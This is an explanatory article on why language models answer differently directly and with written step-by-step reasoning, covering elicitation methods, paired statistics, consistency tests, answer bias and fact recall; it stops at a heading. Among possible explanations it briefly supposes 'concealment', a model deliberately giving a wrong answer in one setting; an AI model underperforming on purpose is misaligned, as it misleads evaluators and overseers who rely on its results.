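# What it shows when a language model answers differently directly and step by step

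## What are direct and procedural answers, and in what ways can they differ?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. When asked a question, it can answer immediately or write out some working first. The two answers sometimes disagree.

Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is prime and requests a one-word answer. The model answers yes. In a new conversation, the same person asks it to try the possible divisors one by one. The model writes that 2, 3 and 5 leave remainders, finds that 7 × 13 = 91, and answers no. A tester who saw only the first reply and one who saw only the second would disagree about whether the model knows that 91 is composite.

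A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network runs once for each token it produces, and each run is called a forward pass. The next forward pass takes in all the text so far, including the new token. So a model that opens its reply to a question about 91 with "yes" has had one forward pass to produce that answer, while a model that first writes "7 × 13 = 91" can use that line when it answers.

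A direct answer has no written reasoning before it, while a procedural answer follows written intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT). *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the right answer is 1854. A direct answer might consist of only the two tokens "185" and "4". With a chain of thought, the output might be something like "1856 minus 2 equals 1854", and the researcher has to find the answer inside it.

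An answer is direct if the model gives it before writing any reasoning, even if a page of justification follows. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had models write their reasoning after the answer, and the models solved maths word problems about as often as they did with no reasoning.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports a real counterpart to the invented 91 example. It asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether each of 500 primes between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and both models got more than half of them wrong. Across this and two other sets of questions, GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, so the verdict came first and the explanation had to fit it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and offered 13 × 745 as proof, though that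 product is 9685. In a separate conversation, it answered that 13 was not a factor of 9677. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions reduced the error rate on primes to 10% or less.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the original failures to the limits of a single forward pass, which in theory is too little computation to test large numbers for primality. They may well be right. But every number in the set was prime, so a model that simply tended to answer "no" would have scored just as badly, and we can't tell from the accuracy figure which explanation is correct.

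The comparison dates from 2022, when Wei and colleagues showed that large models solve more problems if the examples in the prompt include worked steps. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) raised one model's score on arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7% with the phrase "Let's think step by step" and no examples. By 2025 developers were building the choice into the model as a reasoning mode, a setting that makes it write a chain of thought before answering. In February of that year, Anthropic announced what it called the first hybrid model on the market to offer both ways of answering (*Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025), and Alibaba's Qwen3 models followed that spring.

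### How to get a direct answer

The simplest way to get a direct answer is to ask for one. Sprague and colleagues compared prompts like "immediately generate the answer" with "think step by step". Models do not always comply, so the researchers also recorded how far into each output the answer appeared. Instructions have another weakness with newer models. They shape the reply that the user sees, but a model in reasoning mode may have written a long chain of thought before that reply begins.

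Where the developer allows it, switching off the reasoning mode deals with this. Qwen3 normally begins its turn with a marked-off section for its thinking. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), switching the mode off fills in that section in advance and leaves it empty, and the model, which has seen many such examples in training, goes straight to the answer. Developers tend to present the two modes as one model with more or less time. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), for example, describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mode as "the very same model" making more effort. But the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Qwen3's two modes were trained on different material, one on selected solutions from the model itself and the other on a separately curated set of replies. Although the modes share a network, some of the difference between their answers could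 come from that training and have little to do with the written steps.

The most forceful method is prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply and stopping where the answer goes. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Messages* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, with the reply already begun as "The best answer is (", so that the natural next token is a letter. Kojima and colleagues did much the same for their direct condition, ending the prompt with words such as "The answer is".

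These methods are not interchangeable. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study of open models that handle images and video, compared reasoning switched off with reasoning switched on but cut to zero tokens. Neither setting lets the model write any steps, but accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the zero-token setting for Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma models, whose prompts for the two settings differ by a line or a flag. Researchers who used only one of the settings could mistake a gap of that size for an effect of reasoning. Switching reasoning off also doesn't guarantee a direct answer. Google Cloud's *Thinking* warns that with the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash at zero, "reasoning-style text might still be present" in the output, so someone has to read the output to check.

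By late 2026, many of the strongest commercial models no longer let users turn reasoning off. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that return an error when a request tries to do so. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the setting for no reasoning, and Google does not allow it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Prefilling is also becoming less available. It never worked with Claude's extended thinking switched on, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026 warn that Claude Haiku 5.5, which lets users turn reasoning off at most effort levels, can refuse a prefilled reply. When reasoning can't be turned off, a researcher can still ask for an immediate answer and check whether the response contains a reasoning section, since Claude models sometimes skip it on simple requests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are easier to work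 with because the researcher controls the whole prompt and can close the thinking section by hand at any point. *S1Arena-MM* does this after 0, 128, 256 and so on up to 2,048 tokens, which gives a scale that starts with the direct answer.

### Five outcomes for one question

Take a question with more than two possible answers: what is the smallest number above 1 that divides 91? The right answer is 7.

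| Outcome | Direct answer | Procedural answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 7 | 7 |
| Only the direct answer right | 7 | 13, after the steps wrongly rule out 7 |
| Only the procedural answer right | 91, as if it were prime | 7 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 91 | 91, after the steps stop at 5 |
| Both wrong in different ways | 91 | 13, after the steps wrongly rule out 7 |

The original question, whether 91 is prime, cannot produce the last row, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same. A model with a settled false belief would fall in the fourth row, which is easy to overlook because the answers agree and agreement can look like confirmation.

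The answers differ in the other three rows. Such a difference counts as a divergence only if it is larger than how much the model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt several times.

Accuracy scores do not show how many questions fall in each row. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the largest Qwen3 model scored 71.1% with reasoning and 62.9% without, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The 8.2-point gap is the share of questions that only the procedural answer got right, minus the share that only the direct answer got right. Reasoning could have corrected 8.2% of the answers and spoiled none, or corrected 20% and spoiled 11.8%.

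Steps do spoil answers sometimes. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Kojima and colleagues' main model scored 68.8% directly and 64.6% with steps, so at least 4.2% of the questions must have gone right only when the model answered directly. Those runs always took the most probable token, which rules out random sampling as the cause. (Sprague and colleagues' review of the literature found that steps help mainly with maths and logic.)

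### Three contrasts that are easy to confuse

People often report that a model "knows" one thing and "says" another, and they may mean any of three comparisons.

The comparison so far has been between two responses to the same question, one with steps and one without.

We can also compare the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer in a single response, which doesn't require a direct answer. For example, a model might write "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime" and then answer "prime" on the last line. When the Qwen team collected worked solutions to start training the reasoning mode, they removed responses with this kind of mismatch between the thinking and the summary. Even when the two match, the final answer may not depend on the steps. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, describes experiments in which researchers deleted a model's entire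 chain of thought and accuracy on easy tests hardly changed.

This comparison is hard to make on closed models. Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, and a different model writes that summary. OpenAI does not return the reasoning text through its API. If a summary conflicts with an answer, the summary could be inaccurate.

The remaining comparison is between stating a rule and using it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its own lines did not rhyme. The researchers then tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when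 they had to produce an example of the concept, and 40% when they had to edit one. When judging whether a given example fits the concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate on a scale where pure guessing scores 100%.

Defining a concept and giving an example of it are different tasks, so the two responses are not direct and procedural answers to the same question. Step-by-step reasoning does not obviously close the gap between defining a concept and using it, either. DeepSeek-R1, the only dedicated reasoning model among the seven, failed 39% of the time at producing examples and 52% at editing them. An equivalent failure would be a model that correctly defines a prime number but calls 91 prime, whether or not it works through the steps.

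### Why the two answers might differ

When the same question does get two different answers, at least seven explanations compete.

- Chance: a model usually picks its tokens partly at random, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes one that gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the same person's birthday.
- Failed recall: the model has stored the fact, but the direct question does not bring it out and the written steps do.
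- Missing computation: the answer takes more work than the model can do before its first token.
- A pull on the final answer: something other than the working, such as a hint in the prompt or a habit of answering "yes", moves one answer and leaves the other alone.
- A slip in the steps: the method is sound and one line is wrong, as in many of the 50 failed chains of thought that Wei and colleagues read, 46% of which they judged almost correct.
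- Concealment: the model can produce the right answer and deliberately gives a wrong one in one of the two settings.
- A belief held in one setting and not another: the model treats a claim as true when someone asks about it outright and as false when it reasons the matter through, or the other way round.

Several of these explanations fit the 91 example equally well. Missing computation is the most obvious, since dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn takes several steps. But the model could also have learned 7 × 13 = 91 from its training text and failed to recall it when asked directly. Or it may lean towards "prime" for any odd number that does not end in 5. Testing a number such as 8,633, which is 89 × 97, would help a little to tell these explanations apart, because a model is much less likely to have seen its factors in training. If the model did well on familiar composites and badly on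 numbers like 8,633, its direct answers would depend mostly on recall.

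## How is the difference measured, and what can produce it by accident?

Chance is the first explanation to rule out. Researchers check for it with a paired design, in which the same model answers each question several times directly and several times step by step, each time in a new conversation.

Suppose a researcher asks 200 questions, once in each mode, and marks the answers.

| | Procedural answer right | Procedural answer wrong |
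|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 100 | 10 |
| Direct answer wrong | 50 | 40 |

The model scores 75% with written steps and 55% without. On 140 questions the two modes had the same result, so those questions carry no information about which mode is better. The evidence is in the other 60, which statisticians call discordant. If the modes were equally good, a discordant question would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, and we would expect about 30 of each kind. The actual split is 50 to 10. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, turns that imbalance into a single number:

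(50 − 10)² / (50 + 10) = 1600 / 60 ≈ 26.7

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value as high as 26.7 less than once in a million. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which makes the test a little more cautious and would lower the 26.7 to about 25. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses that version to compare two ways of scoring the same model.

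A paired test needs fewer questions than a comparison of two separate samples. Across 40 pairs of models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) puts the median saving at a factor of 2.15. But a small experiment can still miss a real difference. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, gives a formula for the smallest true gap that an experiment would detect four times out of five:

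2.8 × √(share of questions that are discordant / number of questions)

In the example, 30% of the 200 questions are discordant, so the formula gives a smallest detectable gap of about 11 percentage points, well below the observed 20. One comparison in the video study, also of 200 questions, had 18 discordant questions in one direction and 17 in the other. Its smallest detectable gap was 8.3 points, so the near-tie is compatible with a real difference of 5 points.

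### Subtracting the noise

McNemar's test compares the counts of the two kinds of discordant question. Their total mixes real changes with noise, so a report that the model changed its answer on 60 of 200 questions, or 30%, would include both.

Say that a model gets a certain question right with probability p when it answers directly and with probability q when it writes out steps. If we take one answer of each kind, the chance that one is right and the other wrong is

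p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The model also disagrees with itself within each mode. Two direct answers differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), and two procedural answers with probability 2q(1 − q). The mean of those is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the disagreement between modes gives

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

So the excess depends only on how far apart the two probabilities are, and it is zero when they are equal.

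| p (direct) | q (procedural) | Disagreement between modes | Mean disagreement within a mode | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When p and q are both 0.5, half of all pairs disagree even though the two modes are identical. If q rises to 0.6, the modes differ, but the raw disagreement rate is still one half.

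A researcher has to estimate these quantities from samples. Suppose a model answers one question ten times in each mode and gets it right three times directly and eight times step by step. Of the 100 ways to pair a direct answer with a step-by-step one, 62 disagree. Within each mode there are 45 pairs, of which 21 disagree for direct answers and 16 for step-by-step answers, an average of 41%. Disagreement between the modes therefore exceeds disagreement within them by about 21 percentage points. Squaring the observed gap between 0.3 and 0.8 would give 25%, which is too high because sampling noise pushes the two observed rates apart even when the true rates are the same. A researcher can't make this correction with only one answer per mode. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes separate terms for the number of answers per question on each side of a comparison,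 so researchers can work out in advance what difference an experiment could detect.

The excess disagreement, averaged over a whole test, picks up changes that McNemar's test misses. If writing steps raises the chance of a right answer from 0.2 to 0.8 on half the questions and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 on the other half, accuracy is 50% in both modes and the discordant questions split evenly, yet the excess is 36%.

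Comparing only correctness also misses a switch from one wrong answer to another, such as from 91 to 13 for the smallest divisor of 91. Comparing the answers themselves detects it. The same subtraction then gives half the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between an answer's probabilities in the two modes. If a model always answers 91 directly and 13 after writing steps, the result is 100%, while comparing correctness would show no difference.

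Some researchers avoid sampling by always taking the most probable token. This makes answers repeatable, but it can make a trivial shift in probability look like a reversal. If "yes" has a probability of 51% after one prompt and 49% after another, the model's answer changes from "yes" to "no".

### Older tests of consistency

Researchers tested models for contradictory answers before reasoning modes existed, and papers still use the names of those tests. Most of the tests compare something other than a direct answer and a step-by-step one.

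Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 models for two kinds of consistency. One of these, hypothetical consistency, is a model's ability to predict its own response to a prompt. The researchers had each model continue a passage by a few words, then asked which of five continuations it would write. One was its own, three came from other models and one came from the original text, so guessing would score 20%. The strongest GPT-3 model picked its own words 26% to 31% of the time on Wikipedia passages, and the smaller ones did no better than chance. GPT-4 reached 59.9% on everyday dialogue but only 18% to 27% on Wikipedia. The models wrote no intermediate steps, either when continuing the passage or when choosing a continuation.

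A test of compositional consistency compares a model's answer to a whole problem with its answer to the same problem after one part has been worked out. For (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), the model first answers 2 × 3 on its own. If it answers 6, the researcher asks for 6 + (6 / 2) and checks whether the total matches the model's answer to the original expression. GPT-4 and the strongest GPT-3 model both gave consistent answers less than half the time on nested arithmetic. In 90% of the arithmetic failures, the model had solved the small part correctly and then gave different totals. I think most of these failures reflect a limit on computation, because the model had to give every total directly and the researcher had already done one step of the second problem for it. They are weak evidence that the model held two conflicting views about arithmetic.

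Those models are long out of date. More recently, in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to compare every pair in sets of items, for example by which came first, and counted the answers that clashed with a single ordering built from the model's own replies. On one set of 20 items from the arts, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an inconsistency score of 3.7%, while DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a reasoning mode, scored 8.4%. OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern, with 14.7% for o4-mini, which reasons, and 4.2% for GPT-4o. So reasoning doesn't reliably remove contradictions, though comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of writing steps.

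A third measure, the compositionality gap, comes from Press and colleagues (2022). They asked GPT-3 models questions that join two facts, such as the birth year of a particular book's author, and found that the models often failed the joint question after answering both parts correctly. The gap is the share of joint questions that a model gets wrong among those where it knows both parts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each. It fell from 72% to 39% as Meta's Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but it did not improve between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion version. The gap was smaller for reasoning models, at 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

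The gap is still there in 2026 when models have to answer directly. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning off, and kept only questions whose separate facts each model had already answered correctly. The models joined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time. When the prompt stated the facts using invented names, the same models joined them every time. Closed models have improved on such questions. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-fact questions correctly with no visible steps, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4.

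Generator–validator consistency compares a model's answer with its own judgment of that answer. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, report that ChatGPT in September 2023 answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. If the test only asked a model whether its answers were correct, a model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent. The researchers therefore asked for a deliberately wrong answer about half the time, or showed the model its answer and an alternative in random order, so that blind approval would score 50%. GPT-4 averaged 76%, ranging from close to chance (52%) on a task about conflicting instructions to 95% on factual questions.

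*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) updates this method with 10 models and 3,951 test cases, adjusts each test's score for guessing, and checks that the results hold when the tests are repeated. Agreement still varied across models and tests. In one case, Gemini 2.5 rejected its own description of football's six-yard line. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also distinguishes checking an answer that a user proposes from checking one the model produced itself. In both cases, producing an answer and judging it are different tasks, so a mismatch between them doesn't show what written steps would change.

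### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Even a statistically reliable difference between direct and step-by-step answers may come from how the researcher set up the conditions. A common fault is that the model reasons even in the direct condition.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a set of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. With reasoning on, the model solved 63% and wrote about 11,400 tokens per answer. With reasoning off, it solved 24% and wrote about 4,000. The answers are whole numbers below 1,000, which take only a few tokens to write, so nearly all of those 4,000 tokens were working that the model wrote after the empty thinking section. In its working on one geometry problem, it wrote "Wait — this is not correct" before giving a final answer of 51. The correct answer was 113. The prompt may have caused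 some of this working, since the version of the problem printed in the paper starts by asking the model to reason step by step.

A second model, used as a judge, classified 92% to 100% of the supposedly direct outputs from three sizes of Qwen3 on three tests as containing reasoning. The 39-point gap on AIME24 is therefore between shorter and longer worked solutions. It probably understates the gap between step-by-step and truly direct answers, because even a short worked solution helps with competition maths.

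Developers have not easily fixed the problem by retraining. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a later version of Qwen3-4B that its developers released as a non-thinking model. It averaged 9,932 tokens per AIME24 answer and solved 63%, close to the 68% that the hybrid version solved with reasoning on. The researchers' own method, which gives each mode its own copy of part of the network, reduced the length to 4,101 tokens, still much longer than a direct answer.

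Both papers count words such as "wait" and "hmm" as signs of leaked reasoning. This detects reasoning that includes second-guessing, but misses a solution worked out steadily. With reasoning off, the hybrid Qwen3-4B averaged 12,506 tokens but only 0.17 of these words per AIME24 response. It's safer to count all the tokens before the final answer.

The best control is to leave the model no room to write out steps. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* includes "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number" in its prompt and, on models that allow prefilling, starts the reply with "Answer:". A researcher can then discard any response that shows working before the answer, but has to drop the same questions from the procedural condition too. The model may be more likely to reason on hard questions, so dropping them only from the direct condition could make direct answering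 look better than it is. The paper also tests whether meaningless filler text before the answer helps, a control that matters for recall.

Reasoning that the provider does not show is harder to exclude. Google does not let users switch off reasoning on Gemini 3 Pro, so the 60% score on two-fact questions depends on a workaround. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* prefilled the model's reply through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Twenty solved examples in the prompt made such responses much rarer. The score could be too low, because the unusual format may confuse the model and some of the rejected responses may have been right. It could also be too high if OpenRouter sometimes failed to return the model's reasoning, which the paper considers possible but unlikely.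 Where a provider reports the number of reasoning tokens for each response, that count is better evidence than an empty reasoning field.

### A bias towards "yes"

A model may favour one of the available answers whatever the question, as GPT-4 may have done with "no" on the prime numbers.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme case of this tendency in a small model. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others had one edit that made it invalid. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it scored exactly 50%.

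The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, and tested it on forms of argument that were not in its training data. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, the probe rated the valid one higher about 96% of the time. Some of this accuracy came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe that could not use the premises still scored about 82%. But the network's activations clearly contained information that its answers did not reflect.

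Most of this information was also available without a probe. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score, and here the margin by which YES outscored NO was usually larger for valid conclusions. When a valid conclusion was paired with an invalid one, the valid one had the larger margin 89% of the time. But YES also outscored NO for invalid conclusions. When the researchers required YES to win by a fixed amount, which they chose using other forms of argument, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Including four solved examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mainly by shifting the scores so that YES no longer always won. With written reasoning, accuracy was 90.2%.

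In a paired comparison, reasoning would therefore appear to add 40 percentage points. Changing the cut-off recovers 31 of them with no written steps, so only about 9 could come from some other effect of reasoning, such as extra computation. This split is rough because reasoning could both correct the bias and add computation. It also comes from a very small model. Another model, Qwen3-4B, scored 93.2% on the same arguments without any correction, and adjusting its cut-off did not help.

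A balanced set of questions reveals this bias but does not remove it. To remove it, a researcher must either use the token scores to adjust the cut-off or ask a question that has no yes-or-no answer, such as "What is the smallest divisor of 91?" Replacing YES and NO with arbitrary letters is riskier. With one arrangement of A and B as labels, Qwen3-4B's scores ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards.

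### Wording, parsing and length limits

Two prompts that ask for different kinds of answer have to be worded differently, and the wording itself can affect the results. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of five models with different phrasings, answer labels and option orders. Accuracy fell steadily as the models' scores shifted further towards one answer. For Qwen3-4B, correcting the cut-off for each prompt reduced the standard deviation in accuracy between prompts from 10.7 points to 2.2. Much of the apparent sensitivity to phrasing was this same bias towards one answer, which varied in strength between prompts.

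Models can also change their answers after edits that should make no difference. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, graded edits to questions and to written reasoning from 0 (does not affect the argument) to 3 (clearly supports another answer). Models often switched answers after weak edits to the question, but did so less after weak edits to the reasoning. A researcher who changes a question's wording between modes could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the mode.

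A procedural prompt that includes a request to check for errors may simply make the model more sceptical, which would look like better reasoning on a test full of false claims. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models workplace message threads in which one of four sources backed its estimate with impossible statistics. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time when it reviewed a single such claim in isolation, but it questioned the same kind of flaw in its reasoning in only 15% of the full threads. Telling models to verify the statistics made some of them rely less on the bad source, but also less on sources with valid statistics. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, reliance fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones, on a scale where 1 means following the source completely.

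To control for wording, researchers write several versions of both the direct and the step-by-step prompt, and treat the version as another source of noise. They then measure how much answers within one mode disagree across wordings, and subtract that from the disagreement between modes.

Errors can also arise when software reads the answers. Qwen3-8B scored 84.8% on the logic test, well below the smaller Qwen3-4B, because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO and were counted as wrong. It scored 93.7% on the responses that did contain an answer. Chen and colleagues accepted only the letter of the chosen option, so a model that wrote out its own continuation instead got no credit. Such errors rarely affect both modes equally, because a one-word reply is easy to read, while a page of working may mention several candidate answers. Researchers should report unreadable responses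 separately and read a sample of responses from each mode.

Length limits mostly hurt the step-by-step answer. Qwen3-8B needed about 11,400 tokens on average for an AIME24 problem, so a limit of 2,000 would cut off most of its solutions and could make reasoning look harmful. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens. Their questions were much easier than competition maths, but the limit could still explain part of the 31% gap that remained for DeepSeek-R1. A researcher should record how many responses hit the limit and raise it until the scores stop changing. A tight limit on the direct answer helps by preventing hidden working, as long as the model doesn't use up the limit on an opening phrase.

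### Questions the model has seen before

If a test question and its answer were in the training text, the model may answer directly from memory, which makes the two modes look more alike than they are. Memorisation can also make them look more different, if the model has memorised a worked solution that it recalls only when it starts writing steps. The AIME24 problems were public before Qwen3 came out in 2025, so either effect could have changed its scores on them.

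Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, though this won't work for newer models trained on those articles. On questions that combine facts, a model may also take a shortcut from the first name to the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because that name often appears near hers, without working out the year. They dropped questions where the two names might have appeared together in training. Detkov and colleagues similarly removed any chain of facts in which Wikidata, a public database, directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain.

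The strictest control against memorisation is to invent the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked the models to combine facts without written steps. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. Memorisation can't explain the successes, because no training text had put those facts together. The failures are harder to interpret, because facts learned in a short burst of extra training may be less usable than facts the model met many times in its original training. A test built entirely from invented facts could therefore underestimate what the model can do directly with facts it knows well.

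## Why can a model recall some facts only after reasoning?

Some questions require only recalling a fact, with no steps to work out. Asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on. Its chain of thought contained no useful information, only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search it could not run.

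*Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) points out that one would expect a model either to have such a date stored or not. The year 2018 can't be deduced from the question, so a correct step-by-step answer suggests that the model had the date stored all along and couldn't recall it directly. But the model might also have made a better guess, or worked the date out from something else it knew.

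### Encoded facts and known facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot retrieve. Their test set, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact comes from the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

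Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model receives the article's opening, cut off just before Paterson's name, and must continue it. In the other, the same text is followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The researchers turned reasoning off for both, so the model could not work out the name in writing. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either task.

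Four more questions test knowledge without the article. Two ask for the bassist, once in the article's wording and once in everyday language, and two ask for the band that Paterson helped to form. A model counts as knowing the fact only if it succeeds at all four. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four. Each model answered every question eight times and succeeded at a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

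The results sort each fact into one of five profiles. The table gives the shares for two of the 13 models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 61.6% | 72.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 21.5% | 14.9% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.8% | 0.3% |
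| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0% | 1.6% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, GPT-5 fails to recall 34% of the facts despite encoding them, and the share for Gemini 3 Pro is 26%. Reasoning reduces those shares to 12% and 11%.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions, because encoding a fact requires at least one success out of two, while knowing it requires four out of four. If a model succeeded on 90% of questions of every kind, and its successes were independent, it would count as encoding 99% of facts but knowing only 66%. Successes on the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. Still, GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of its encoded facts in the article's direction and 74% in reverse, but only about 65% in both. It recalls many of the remaining facts in one direction but not the other. The comparison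 between reasoning on and off avoids this problem because it uses the same four questions for both.

Direct recall is weakest for obscure facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. It directly recalls 63.3% of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6% in the second. Reasoning adds 20.1 percentage points for the obscure facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. It also helps GPT-5 more with reversed questions (19 points) than with questions in the original direction (12 points). If reasoning helps retrieval, we would expect larger gains where recall is weakest, but a low starting score also leaves more room to improve.

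The multiple-choice results are harder to explain away. When the right answer was among the options, reversed questions were no harder than the others, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed ones. So the models often recognised answers they could not produce.

### How often a recovered fact was already encoded

Among models with a built-in reasoning mode, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models did not know directly. It recovered far fewer of the non-encoded facts, 5% to 20% according to the paper and 5% to 15% according to a summary by Calderon and Yona (2026), also called *Empty shelves or lost keys?*. The profile shares for the individual models work out at about 4% to 19%, which supports the wider range.

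These rates do not tell us how likely it is that a recovered fact was encoded. That also depends on how many facts of each kind the model missed. Suppose that a strong model, answering directly, misses 30 encoded facts and 3 non-encoded ones, and that reasoning recovers 50% of the first kind and 10% of the second. On average it recovers 15 encoded facts and 0.3 others:

15 / (15 + 0.3) ≈ 98%

A weaker model might miss 20 encoded facts and 50 non-encoded ones. At the same rates, reasoning recovers 10 and 5:

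10 / (10 + 5) ≈ 67%

A switch from a wrong answer to a right one is therefore weaker evidence that the second model had stored the fact, because that model is missing more facts that it could guess or deduce.

Real models also differ in their recovery rates. The next table applies the same calculation to the shares that Calderon and colleagues report, all as percentages of the facts tested.

| Model | Encoded, missed directly | Not encoded | Recovered, encoded | Recovered, not encoded | Encoded share of recoveries |
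|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.8 | 1.9 | 14.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.7 | 4.8 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 96% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39.3 | 17.2 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.2 | 23.6 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13.5 | 85.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

GPT-5 mini fits the pattern of the example. It lacks more facts than GPT-5, and a smaller share of the facts it recovered were encoded. Gemma 3 27B lacks even more facts, but its encoded share stays high because reasoning recovers only about 2% of the facts it lacks. Gemma has no reasoning mode, so the researchers prompted it to think step by step. About half of the facts Gemma 3 1B recovered were not encoded, although each 0.5% in that row is only about ten facts.

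### A hundred attempts with reasoning on and off

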